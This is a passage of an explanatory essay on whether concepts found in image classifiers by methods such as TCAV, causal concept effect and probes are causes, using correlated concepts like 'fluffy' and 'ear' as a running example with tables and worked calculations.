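# Are a model's learned concepts causes? Concept explanations, correlated concepts and the case of the fluffy ear

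## What does it mean for a model's concept to be a cause?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat". Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes these numbers on labelled pictures until the network labels the pictures correctly. Nobody writes the rules the network follows, and people can't understand them by reading the arithmetic. Researchers therefore devised concept-based explanations, which describe the reasons for an answer in familiar words, such as that the network answered "cat" because of the whiskers, the fur and the pointed ears.

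Researchers in this field use the word "concept" fairly loosely. In the survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) take a concept to be any notion that natural language can describe. By that standard, "ear" and "fluffy" are both concepts, and "fluffy ear" is a composite concept made up of the two.

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) describes the standard account of how networks form concepts, using a classifier of cats, dogs and cows as an example. The first layers detect colours and textures, intermediate layers combine these into fur, eyes and ears, and the last layer combines the parts into animals. This account is causal, because it implies that the network detects a cat partly by detecting an ear, and an ear by detecting something simpler. Räz finds some evidence that networks learn relations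 between concepts, but considers the methods for detecting the concepts unreliable.

### Reading a concept from the activations

Suppose the animal classifier receives a photograph of a cat. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. The numbers a layer computes for this photograph are its activations. Together they form a vector, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

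Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) described the method that most later work follows in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To look for "fluffy", a researcher collects a set of photographs of fluffy things (about 30 were enough for some of their experiments) and a set of random photographs. She runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to separate the two sets with a flat boundary. The concept vector for "fluffy" is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the fluffy set. Kim and colleagues used these vectors to compute a concept score, their measure of how much a concept matters to the network's answer.

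If the probe sorts new photographs correctly, the layer holds information about fluffiness. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) describes this as the basic check in the field. It is a modest check. As Kim and colleagues point out, the method returns a vector for any set of pictures, even a random one. The researcher also chooses the vector's name, which may not match what the network responds to. Räz gives the example of a network that responds to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees an aeroplane. A probe for "fluffy" could similarly be detecting blurred outlines, and nobody would notice as long as fluffy things have them.

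### Correlation and intervention

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how an explanation can mistake a correlated concept for a cause. In its example, cars and bicycles mostly appear together in the training pictures, with a correlation of 0.8, but the network has learned to recognise bicycles by their own looks. Editing the cars out of the pictures barely changes the answer "bicycle". Many explanation methods will still list "car" as a reason for that answer, because cars and the answer occur together.

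Two different quantities are in play, and a single line of notation separates them:

P(answer is "bicycle" | car present) versus P(answer is "bicycle" | do(car present)).

The left-hand probability is for pictures that happen to contain a car, and the right-hand one is for pictures where someone has put a car in, whatever else they show. Putting the car in is an intervention, which *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) represents with the do-operator. The operator deletes whatever normally determines a variable, fixes that variable at a constant, and keeps the rest of the model unchanged. In the bicycle example, the left-hand probability is high, while the right-hand one is no higher than it would be without the car. The difference comes from confounding. Street scenes often contain both cars and bicycles, so the two occur together even though neither affects how the network treats the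 other.

The notation reflects an old idea about causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes it as regarding causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects". On this view, if changing one thing doesn't change another, the first isn't a cause of the second, however closely the two are correlated.

Concepts that appear in the same part of an image are especially easy to confuse. One kind of concept score rises when the region that shows the concept overlaps the region that matters to the decision. Skin colour and smiling can occupy the same part of a face, so both may score high even though only one affects the decision, according to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025). On a cat with fluffy ears, "fluffy" and "ear" cover almost the same pixels.

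### Three places to intervene

"Fluffiness caused the answer" can mean several things, depending on where someone turns the handle.

One place a concept can be a cause is the scene in the photograph. For Goyal and colleagues, the objects, background and light cause the pixels, and the pixels cause the output, so a concept in the scene can affect a trained classifier only through the image. To test a concept's effect, one would shave the cat, or edit the photograph to show the same cat shaved, and run the classifier again. The causal concept effect is the average change in output over many such edits, and measuring it doesn't require looking inside the network. The definition assumes that one can change a concept and leave all the others as they were. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail, for instance when concepts exclude each other.

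A researcher can also intervene on the activations, keeping the photograph the same and editing the numbers inside the network. For example, they can remove the "fluffy" direction from a layer and run the remaining layers on the result.

The last place exists only in networks built for the purpose. In a concept bottleneck model, designers train one layer so that each unit stands for a named concept, and the model computes its answer from those units alone. If the "fluffy" unit is at 0.1 for a plainly fluffy cat, a user can overwrite it with 1. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes replacing a predicted concept with its true value as a special case of a do-intervention.

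A result at one of these places does not establish the same result at the others. Shaving the cat might change the answer because it changes the animal's silhouette, even if the "fluffy" direction in the activations has no effect on the answer. Pushing the activations along the "fluffy" vector might change the answer even if the vector represents blur. In a bottleneck model, the designers connect the "fluffy" unit to the output, so it would be odd if the unit had no influence, but this connection does not guarantee that the unit responds to fur.

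### Readable is not the same as used

A probe can find a concept in a network that doesn't rely on it, and overlooking this causes much of the confusion about concepts as causes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows how much what a probe finds can differ from what a network relies on. The paper studies a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and keeps a separate vector, or token, for each patch at every layer, plus one token that gathers information about the whole picture. Huang and Chang trained one with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten of them, on an empty grid, and it reached perfect accuracy.

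They then took a picture with two objects and a copy with one deleted, leaving object A. They ran the network on each and replaced object A's token in the one-object run with its token from the two-object run. In the middle layers this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though object A looks the same in both pictures and probes were poor at reading the count from object tokens at that depth. In the final layers, probes read the count from object tokens with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but swapping those tokens had no effect on the answer. Probes could read the count from the whole-picture token with above 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping it changed the answer only in the last layers.

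The experiment used one small network and a toy task, but one clear example is enough to show that information can be readable without affecting the output, and this is one. The evidence for the opposite finding, that information can affect the output without being readable, is weaker. Huang and Chang used linear probes, and a more flexible probe might have found the count in the middle layers. Transplanting a token also transfers everything else it contains. Huang and Chang concede that swapping tokens identifies which ones matter but doesn't settle whether they matter because they carry reliable information about the count.

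Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a similar finding in human vision. Researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. Hu and colleagues also warn that an intervention that changes the outcome shows that a component is relevant, but may not show what the component does. When experimenters briefly silence one song region in a zebra finch, the bird's singing suffers at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream. For a network, they recommend stating beforehand what operation a component performs, and deriving from that which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

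### What is wrong with the fluffy ear?

All of this concerns single concepts, whereas the fluffy ear is a composite. The example comes from the survey by Lee and colleagues, who list the "lack of causality of concepts" among problems they consider well known and will not discuss in detail. They explain it in brackets as "fluffy & ear not necessarily implies the composite fluffy ear" and cite *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022). That study used drawn shapes and found that constituent concepts were readable, but found no evidence that the representations of composites depend on them directly. Lovering and Pavlick write that "important questions about causality remain open", so their paper does not support calling the lack of causality well known.

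The parenthesis is also ambiguous, and the evidence it calls for depends on how one takes it.

An image can contain something fluffy and an ear without containing a fluffy ear, as when a cat has smooth ears and a fluffy tail. This is a point of logic that doesn't depend on neural networks, but it exposes a weakness in explanations that merely list concepts, since "fluffy, ear" fits this cat as well as one with fluffy ears and a smooth tail. Testing whether a model can tell the two cats apart requires pictures of both, with labels that record which part is fluffy. A model that treats them alike has failed at binding, which means keeping track of which property belongs to which part. Kim and colleagues' probe takes a whole layer as input and gives one result per picture, so "fluffy" and "ear" probes of that kind should both be positive for both cats. Schwalbe's review also covers probes that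 examine one position in the image at a time, and these could at least show whether the fluff and the ear are in the same place.

The remark could also mean that the concept vector for "fluffy ear" is not the sum of the vectors for "fluffy" and "ear". Lee and colleagues describe how researchers have treated vector addition as a rough logical "and", and they repeat an example from earlier work in which "wood" plus "green" comes out close to "tree". A wooden bench painted green is both wooden and green but is not a tree, so a sum can be close to a concept's vector and still define the concept poorly. Testing this reading would involve training a separate probe on pictures of fluffy ears, comparing its direction with the sum, and trying both on new pictures, including the smooth-eared cat with the fluffy tail. Either result would describe only the geometry of the activations. The network could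 build "fluffy ear" from "fluffy" and "ear" by a step more complicated than addition, and the vectors could add up just because every picture of a fluffy ear shows an ear and something fluffy.

On the reading that justifies the word "causality", one concept causes another if the network uses the first to compute the second. Suppose there are two networks. In the first, early layers detect edges and textures, later layers use these to detect "fluffy" and "ear", and the network computes "fluffy ear" from those two results. In the second, the network computes all three concepts separately from the edges and textures. Probes would find all three concepts in both networks, and would find them correlated, because they all depend on the same picture. This is confounding again, but inside the network. An intervention can distinguish the two cases. If we remove "fluffy" from the activations and leave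 "ear" unchanged, the first network should lose the ability to tell a fluffy ear from a smooth one, while the second should keep it.

According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), recent work requires the removal to be complete, so that no trace of the target concept remains for the network to use, and selective, so that unrelated information survives. The removal also has to happen at the right layer. Huang and Chang's object tokens mattered in the middle layers but had no effect in the last ones. Similarly, erasing "fluffy" after the network has computed "fluffy ear" would not show how the network computed it.

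Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) illustrate a subtler problem with a dialogue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, and A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A by mistake, and has him try again until the result matches her prediction. By that standard, no experiment could count against her. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if the definition of a clean intervention comes from the model being tested, every causal model that fits the passive observations passes the test.

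Anyone who erases "fluffy" and finds "fluffy ear" intact can also always claim that the erasure was botched. Deciding what counts as a clean erasure before checking "fluffy ear" guards against this. For instance, the criterion could be that a newly trained probe for "fluffy" performs at chance while the probe for "ear" does as well as before.

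## Does a high concept score show that the model used the concept?

A high concept score alone doesn't show that the network relied on the concept, though readers take it to mean that. In the usual concept explanation, researchers report the score without erasing the concept.

The best-known concept score is TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which Kim and colleagues built on their concept vectors. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether "fluffy" matters to the answer "cat". She first finds the "fluffy" vector with a probe, using fluffy and random pictures, and then collects photographs of cats. For each one she calculates how the network's output for "cat" would respond if its activations moved a tiny distance along the "fluffy" vector. The output she looks at is the logit, the raw number for a class before the network converts it into a probability. In symbols:

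S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) stands for the activations that photograph x produces, h for the rest of the network up to the "cat" logit, and v for the concept vector. The gradient ∇h gives the rate at which the logit rises with each activation, so the directional derivative S(x) is the rate at which the logit rises along v. The TCAV score is the share of cat photographs for which S(x) is positive. If S(x) is positive for 80 out of 100 photographs, the score is 0.8.

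According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), a score near 1 means that moving towards the concept pushes the network towards the class, a low score means that it pushes the network away from the class, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. Kim and colleagues found many scores that match common sense, such as high scores for "red" in fire engines and "striped" in zebras. They also found a high score for "female" in aprons, which is a less comfortable result.

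TCAV's directional derivative describes how the later layers would respond if someone nudged the activations, so it amounts to a very small intervention inside the network. Goyal and colleagues are therefore a little unfair when they describe TCAV as relying purely on correlations. The correlations enter earlier, through the concept vector. If the fluffy pictures also tend to show ears, the vector will point partly towards ears, and nudging the activations along it will move them towards both concepts.

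Since any set of pictures yields a vector, Kim and colleagues train the probe many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and keep the concept only if the scores differ reliably from 0.5. This removed some spurious results, including high scores for "dotted" in zebras. The test doesn't rule out correlated concepts, because a vector that points towards ears every time would also pass.

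Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew roughly what the right answer was. They wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on them, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, networks trained with more wrong captions relied more on the picture, and their TCAV scores for the picture were also higher. This is evidence in TCAV's favour, although it covers only two classes and four networks. The concept pictures were also unusually clean, because the caption concept was made by shuffling all the pixels outside the caption, so the word "cucumber" no longer appeared with a cucumber.

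### The causal concept effect and its non-causal twin

Goyal and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't depend on how someone finds the vector. Written with the do-operator, their causal concept effect is:

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

I is the image, f(I) the classifier's output for a class, C the concept (1 if present, 0 if absent), and E an average over pictures. For comparison they compute the same difference without the interventions, which they call ConExp:

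ConExp = E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0]

ConExp sorts the existing pictures by whether they show the concept and compares the two groups. Both measures use the same units, so any difference between them comes from confounding or chance.

Their simplest test uses pictures of a single bar, which is horizontal or vertical and red or green. The network has to name the bar's orientation. The researchers draw the pictures themselves, so they can recolour a bar without changing anything else. In one version, 60 per cent of the horizontal bars and 40 per cent of the vertical bars are red.

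A classifier that identifies horizontal and vertical bars perfectly, without using colour, can still have a non-zero ConExp for colour. If the two orientations are equally common, but 60 per cent of red bars and 40 per cent of green bars are horizontal, the classifier answers "horizontal" for those same percentages. ConExp is the difference between them, 0.20. Goyal and colleagues measured a ConExp of 0.21 for their trained network, and a causal effect of 0.00.

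When 99 per cent of the horizontal bars and 1 per cent of the vertical ones are red, the same arithmetic gives a ConExp of 0.98 for the colour-blind classifier. The network's measured ConExp was 1.00, but the network was not colour-blind, since recolouring the bars changed its output by 0.58 on average. ConExp would have been almost the same whether or not the network used colour, because it reflects the pictures much more than the network.

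With a composite concept, ConExp is bound to mislead in this way. Any competent detector of fluffy ears gives a low output for pictures with no fluff in them, so its output will correlate with "fluffy" however the network arrives at it. The causal concept effect has trouble too, because its definition requires a composite concept to stay the same when its constituents change. No edit can remove "fluffy" from an ear and leave "fluffy ear" in place, since shaving the cat removes both.

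Goyal and colleagues repeated the comparison on more realistic pictures. They pasted a cut-out object, always at the same size and in the same place, into photographs of bathrooms and showers. They chose these two scenes because networks have trouble telling them apart. When the scenes were easy to distinguish, the networks learned to ignore the object and its effect was zero. They also trained networks to label faces as men or women, using photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They selected the photographs so that blonde hair was more common among the women.

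The table gives their results. The two percentages are the shares of pictures in each class that contain the concept: red in horizontal and vertical bars, the object in bathrooms and showers, and blonde hair in women and men. The last two columns give estimates of the causal effect, made using generated pictures.

| Pictures | Bias | Effect by intervention | ConExp | TCAV | Decoder estimate | Encoder–decoder estimate |
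|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60/40 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Bars | 99/50 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Bars | 98/2 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Bars | 99/1 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Rooms | 60/40 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Rooms | 99/50 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Rooms | 95/5 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Rooms | 99/1 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
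| Faces | 60/40 | 0.05* | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Faces | 99/50 | 0.18* | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Faces | 95/5 | 0.47* | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Faces | 98/2 | 0.45* | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Faces | 99/1 | 0.52* | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

*For faces no exact value exists. These figures come from a separate image generator.

A further test used handwritten digits, each with its own typical colour, and the researchers varied how much the colours of individual pictures differed from it. They averaged the size of the change over all ten outputs, which caps the effect at 0.2, because moving all the probability from one digit to another changes only two outputs. The measured effect of colour fell from 0.094 with the most consistent colours to 0.058 with the least consistent, while ConExp fell from 0.154 to 0.118. A large network relied on the colours more than a small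 one.

### Is the comparison with TCAV fair?

In the table, the TCAV score is 0.76 where the true effect is 0.00, and 0.96 where it is 0.39. The score and the effect measure different things, so most of the gaps between them are weak evidence against TCAV.

TCAV's neutral value is 0.5, while the causal effect's is 0. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) rescales TCAV by taking its distance from 0.5 and dividing by 0.5, which turns 0.76 into 0.52 and 0.96 into 0.92. The gaps between TCAV and the causal effect remain large because the rescaled score still counts the direction of red's influence in each picture and ignores its size. Even if red raised the "horizontal" logit only slightly in every picture, TCAV would be 1. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the method's limitations, and Kim and colleagues had themselves noted that one could use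 a metric that accounts for size. A TCAV score of 1.00 is therefore compatible with a causal effect of 0.58, since red could shift the model's output in the same direction for every picture, but by a moderate amount.

TCAV also uses a different output, the logit, while Goyal and colleagues measure changes in probability. When a network is already certain, lowering its logit from 12 to 11 changes the probability by about one part in a hundred thousand. A concept can therefore steadily influence the logit without visibly changing the probability.

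*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes averaging the derivatives instead of counting their signs, which takes their size into account. But the result is still a rate of change in the logit, not the change in probability from switching a whole concept on. Other concept scores have the same problem. For a comparison on text classifiers, *CEBaB* (2022) had to convert a score based on accuracy into one based on class probabilities before using it as an estimate of a causal effect.

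The fair comparison is whether the scores put the networks in the same order as the true effects, since even a score on an odd scale should be higher for a network that uses colour than for one that ignores it. In the table, TCAV rises with the true effect almost every time, but so does ConExp. Networks trained on more biased pictures mostly rely more on the concept, so any score that follows the bias will also follow the effect.

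In the most telling case, which is not in the table, Goyal and colleagues trained a network on bars with a 90/10 bias. The network gave the same answer whatever colour they made the bar, so the causal effect of colour was zero, but the TCAV score was 1.0. With a 98/2 bias, the causal effect was 0.47 and the TCAV score was 0.96. The network that ignored colour got the higher score, so rescaling the scores would not put the two networks in the right order.

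Goyal and colleagues think TCAV's result was probably wrong because colour and orientation were correlated. When they balanced the colours, TCAV gave colour no importance, which supports this explanation. Schnoor and colleagues offer another possible reason. When a concept has almost no influence, the derivative hovers around zero, and small changes in the concept vector flip its sign. More concept pictures make the vector steadier but don't stop the flipping. If a network responds in much the same way to every picture, all the signs may flip together, and a neutral concept could score 1 or 0 by chance. Schnoor and colleagues score each derivative on a graded scale instead of as yes or no, so one near zero counts as about a half. That would help with the instability, but wouldn't correct a vector that points towards the wrong thing.

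Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, report a case in which the directional derivatives had the wrong sign. They trained a network on pictures of dogs captioned "dog" and cats captioned "cat", then computed the derivatives for the concept "caption reads cat" and the answer "dog". The two had never occurred together in training, so the derivatives should have been negative, but they were positive for every test picture, including those with swapped captions. Here too the researchers had shuffled the other pixels in the concept pictures, so a link between caption and animal in those pictures can't be the explanation. One guess is that the vector stood for something like "has a caption", which would fit either animal. The result concerns one layer of one network, but it makes a high TCAV score harder to trust even as evidence that a concept pushes the model toward an answer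 rather than away from it.

### Estimating the effect without redrawing the picture

Measuring the exact effects in the table required pictures that a researcher could redraw or paste together. Researchers can't retake a celebrity's photograph with only her hair color changed. For such cases, Goyal and colleagues generate the altered pictures with a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. An encoder compresses a picture into a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from that code. "Conditional" means that both networks also receive the picture's class and concept labels, so the code needs to hold only the remaining information, such as the pose and the background.

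Their decoder estimate starts from a random code. The decoder produces two pictures from it, one with the concept label on and one with it off, while the class label stays the same. The researchers run the classifier on both pictures and average the difference in its output over many codes. The encoder–decoder estimate starts from a real picture. The researchers encode it, flip the concept label, decode the result, and compare the classifier's output for the new picture with its output for the original. This version also works for a single picture. One classifier was trained on faces where 95 per cent of the women and 5 per cent of the men wore glasses. It gave a face with glasses a probability of 0.88 of being a woman, and 0.40 when the glasses were removed.

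The decoder estimate stays within about 0.06 of the true effect for the bars and the rooms, much closer than ConExp's. The encoder–decoder estimate is often half the true effect or less, and in one case it is 0.04 when the true effect is 0.39. It seems to be the better of the two on the faces, but the benchmark there is weaker because Goyal and colleagues computed it with another image generator, StarGAN, using the encoder–decoder method. The close agreement may show only that two generators make similar edits when used in the same way. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) later combined StarGAN with an explicit causal model of how the concepts in CelebA affect one another.

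An autoencoder also learns from the biased pictures. If cars and bicycles usually appear together in them, it may add a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle, so the intervention changes both. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this and expect their method to reduce confounding but not remove it.

They propose two checks, which they ran on the coloured digits. The positive check treats the class itself as the concept, since turning a 3 into a 7 should have a large effect on the answer. They got 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. The negative check attaches a meaningless label to half of the pictures at random. This should have no effect, and they got 0.003. They say that failing a check suggests the estimate is badly wrong, but passing doesn't show that it is right.

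The negative check is also rather easy to pass. A random label is unrelated to everything else in the pictures, so the autoencoder has nothing to confuse it with. A harder check would use a label that is correlated with the class but that the classifier can't be using.

Rane and colleagues ran a test of this kind on concept scores, though not on autoencoders. They trained a network to classify photographs of skin lesions after removing every picture that showed the rim of a microscope lens. They then added a rim to some of the test pictures, increasing how often it appeared with melanoma. The network could not have learned to use the rim as a sign of melanoma, but the probe's score for it rose with the correlation and reached 12 per cent of the total across 18 concepts and classes, where an even split would give each about 6 per cent. The TCAV score, rescaled and converted to a share in the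 same way, stayed high and drifted up and down. For a timestamp that no network had seen in training, the TCAV share jumped between 0.5 and 11 per cent from one set of test pictures to the next.

An object absent from a network's training data can still disturb the network, so the rim's true effect need not be exactly zero. But inserting rims into more of the test pictures raised the probe's score without changing the network. Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, analyses all the concepts together and assigns any variation they share to the strongest one. It assigned less than 1 per cent to the rim in the last two layers. ICON is still observational, and Rane and colleagues leave open when its results can be interpreted causally.

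### A different set of pictures gives a different explanation

The concept vector comes from pictures that the researcher picks, so the explanation depends on her choice. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied how much it does by explaining the same network twice, one that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They took their concepts first from ADE20k and then from Pascal, two collections of photographs with labelled objects.

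Ramaswamy and colleagues began with a simple method that predicts the network's answer from the objects in the picture. With ADE20k, the main concepts for an ice-hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. "Dog" was among the top concepts for a cornfield, but only with Pascal. Another method labels each unit in the network with a concept. Of the 123 units they labelled using both collections, 60 received very different labels. One unit was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

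For TCAV, they computed vectors for 32 concepts from each collection and measured the angle between each concept's two vectors. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The average cosine was about 0.08, and for "rock" it was slightly below zero. The probes still worked reasonably well on both collections. Two nearly perpendicular directions can therefore each be used to read the same concept, and the probes' accuracy doesn't show which one, if either, the later layers respond to.

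Ramaswamy and colleagues compared vectors here, not the TCAV scores computed from them. Two different vectors could produce similar scores, but there is little reason to expect that. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) warns that the scores may depend strongly on how one computes the vector and on the "rather arbitrary choice" of pictures without the concept. The network is the same in both cases, so if two explanations disagree about what it used, at least one is incomplete or wrong.

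They also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the scenes they are used to explain. If a network recognises a bathroom by first recognising a toilet, they argue, the toilet should be easier to learn than the bathroom. They trained simple classifiers for the concepts and compared scores on a measure of accuracy that allows for how common each thing is. The median was 7.6 per cent for concepts and 37.5 per cent for scenes. An existing method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom".

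This makes the standard account doubtful but doesn't refute it. A network could combine five unreliable clues into a reliable answer, just as a person can recognise a bathroom in a blurred photograph where no single fixture is clear. The comparison was also uneven, because the scene classifier was fully trained for its task, while the concept classifiers were linear models on top of a network trained for something else. However, using features from a network trained on scenes made no significant difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude more cautiously that concept methods "sometimes learn correlations rather than causations", and suggest generating pictures with and without a concept, much as Goyal and colleagues did.

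### "Necessary" and "sufficient" concepts

Some scores have names that make them sound causal. To measure more than whether a concept matters, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili call a concept necessary for a class if the network never predicts the class without the concept, and sufficient if the network always predicts the class when the concept is present. Two further measures cover the concept's absence.

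To compute the scores, they copy the part of the network after a chosen layer and retrain the copy to detect the concept. They run the original and the copy on a set of unlabelled pictures and look for counterexamples. A counterexample to "necessary" is a picture that the original assigns to the class but in which the copy doesn't detect the concept. They combine the results over many thresholds into a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is supposed to mean no relation.

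When dogs always had the caption "dog", the caption scored 0.98 for how necessary it was to the answer "dog". But this score only measures whether two predictions occur together. If every test picture of a dog has the caption, a network that looks only at the animal will agree with a caption detector just as well as one that reads the caption.

The test with swapped captions is much more informative. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili used pictures with all four combinations of animal (dog or cat) and caption, so the caption no longer indicated the animal. They found that the answer "dog" required the absence of the caption "cat", with a value of 0.96. Because the researchers set the captions independently of the animals, this test comes close to an intervention and suggests that the network used the captions. However, the causal information comes from swapping the captions, not from the measure.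 For ordinary use, the researchers recommend pictures representative of the network's likely inputs, which contain all the usual correlations.

Unrelated predictions can also score well above the neutral value of 0.5. The proof that they score 0.5 assumes that both outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but trained classifiers often give outputs close to 0 or 1. Suppose a network detects sky in 90 per cent of pictures and labels 10 per cent as canyons, and the two are unrelated. Then 90 per cent of the canyon pictures have sky, and 90 per cent of the pictures without sky are not canyons. The measure is the harmonic mean of these two shares, which is 0.9. Sky would look strongly necessary for canyons just because it is common and canyons are rare.

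### Can the explanation reproduce the answer?

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether someone could work out the network's answer from it. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) use this idea in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. They study methods that find their own concepts in the activations, so they don't test TCAV itself. These methods give the user a list of concept vectors and the importance of each. Kumar and Ahuja call an explanation faithful if it represents the network's internal computation.

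Earlier tests mostly deleted the important concepts and measured how much worse the network performed. Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Setting it to zero may leave part of it behind or damage other concepts. The altered activations may also be unlike any the network produces from real pictures, in which case its behaviour would be weak evidence of how it normally works. Other tests fed the concepts into a complicated model to reconstruct the answer, a calculation no human reader of the explanation could do.

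Their own measure, SURF, uses only a weighted sum. For each class it multiplies the strength of each concept in the picture by its stated importance and adds up the results:

predicted logit = Σ (importance of concept × strength of concept)

SURF then compares these predictions with the network's real outputs for every class, not only the top-scoring one. One version measures the average error in the logits, and the other measures the error in the probabilities on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1.

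To check the measure, Kumar and Ahuja applied it to explanations whose quality they knew. A perfect explanation, made from the network's own final weights, had a probability error of 0. The error was 0.862 when the importances were random and 0.883 when the concepts were random too. One earlier measure still gave a perfect score when the importances were random, because it never used them. Under one version of another earlier measure, a perfect explanation picked the same class as the network 9 per cent of the time, while an entirely random one did so 98 per cent of the time.

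They then tested seven methods on a network that recognises objects, using five concepts for each class. The best, a sparse autoencoder, had a probability error of 0.195, while the others ranged from 0.384 to 0.932. Several of them predicted the network's top class more than 98 per cent of the time, so a user who checked only that would have thought them excellent. More concepts helped some methods but not others, and readers can use only a limited number. In an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people recognised 72 per cent of the concepts present in a picture when checking a list of 8, and 57 per cent with a list of 32.

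These results are evidence against the claim that such explanations describe what the network computed. However, SURF somewhat unfairly penalizes methods whose importances were not meant as weights in a sum, because it counts a mismatch in units as an error. SURF also applies only to the network's last layer, where the true computation is already a weighted sum.

Even a perfect SURF result would not show which concepts caused the network's outputs, because SURF compares outputs on a set of test pictures. If "fluffy" and "ear" always occurred together and equally strongly in those pictures, an explanation that gave all the weight to "fluffy" would match the network's outputs as well as one that gave it all to "ear".

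## Why are concepts that occur together in images hard to separate?

If "fluffy" and "ear" nearly always appear together, a researcher who looks for a vector for each can find almost the same vector for both. Simple arithmetic shows that this can happen even when the network represents the two concepts completely separately.

### Two concepts that agree in 95 per cent of images

Suppose that fluffiness in a picture adds a vector u_A to the activations at some layer, and an ear adds a vector u_B. Both vectors have length 1 and they are at right angles, so the network doesn't mix the concepts. A researcher has 1,000 pictures, and in 950 of them the two concepts are either both present or both absent:

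| | Ear | No ear |
|---|---|---|
| Fluffy | 475 | 25 |
| Not fluffy | 25 | 475 |

A common way to find the "fluffy" vector is to average the activations of the fluffy pictures and subtract the average of the others. Of the 500 fluffy pictures, 95 per cent show an ear, so their average contains u_A + 0.95u_B. Of the other 500, 5 per cent show an ear, which contributes 0.05u_B. The same calculation works for "ear", and the differences of means are:

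"fluffy" vector = u_A + 0.9u_B

"ear" vector = 0.9u_A + u_B

cosine = (0.9 + 0.9) / (1 + 0.81) ≈ 0.99

The estimated vectors are about 6 degrees apart, although the true ones are 90 degrees apart. If the later layers respond only to ears, nudging the activations along the "fluffy" vector still has 90 per cent of the effect of nudging them along the "ear" vector. TCAV uses only the sign of the response, so it would give both concepts the same score. More pictures of the same kind don't help, because the average just gets closer to the wrong vector.

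A regression can separate the concepts in principle. It finds the two vectors that best reproduce the activations when added up according to each picture's labels. In effect, it compares fluffy with non-fluffy pictures separately among pictures with an ear and among those without. The ear cancels out in both comparisons, and on average the regression returns exactly u_A and u_B.

But each of these comparisons sets 475 pictures against only 25. If the activations vary randomly with variance σ² in each direction, the simple difference between two groups of 500 has a variance of σ²(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.004σ². Each smaller comparison has a variance of σ²(1/25 + 1/475), or about 0.042σ², and averaging the two gives 0.021σ². That is 5.3 times the variance of the simple difference, so the researcher needs 5.3 times as many pictures for the same precision. In general, the variance grows by a factor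 of 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the concepts, here 0.9. At a correlation of 0.99, the factor is about 50.

The problem is worse with the small picture sets that people often use for probes. A set of 30 fluffy pictures drawn from this collection would contain, on average, one or two without an ear, and in about a fifth of such sets every picture would have one. Labelling mistakes add to the problem. If annotators get "ear" wrong in 1 per cent of the 1,000 pictures, they create nine or ten false exceptions, so about one in six of the apparent exceptions is a mistake.

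### When there are no exceptions

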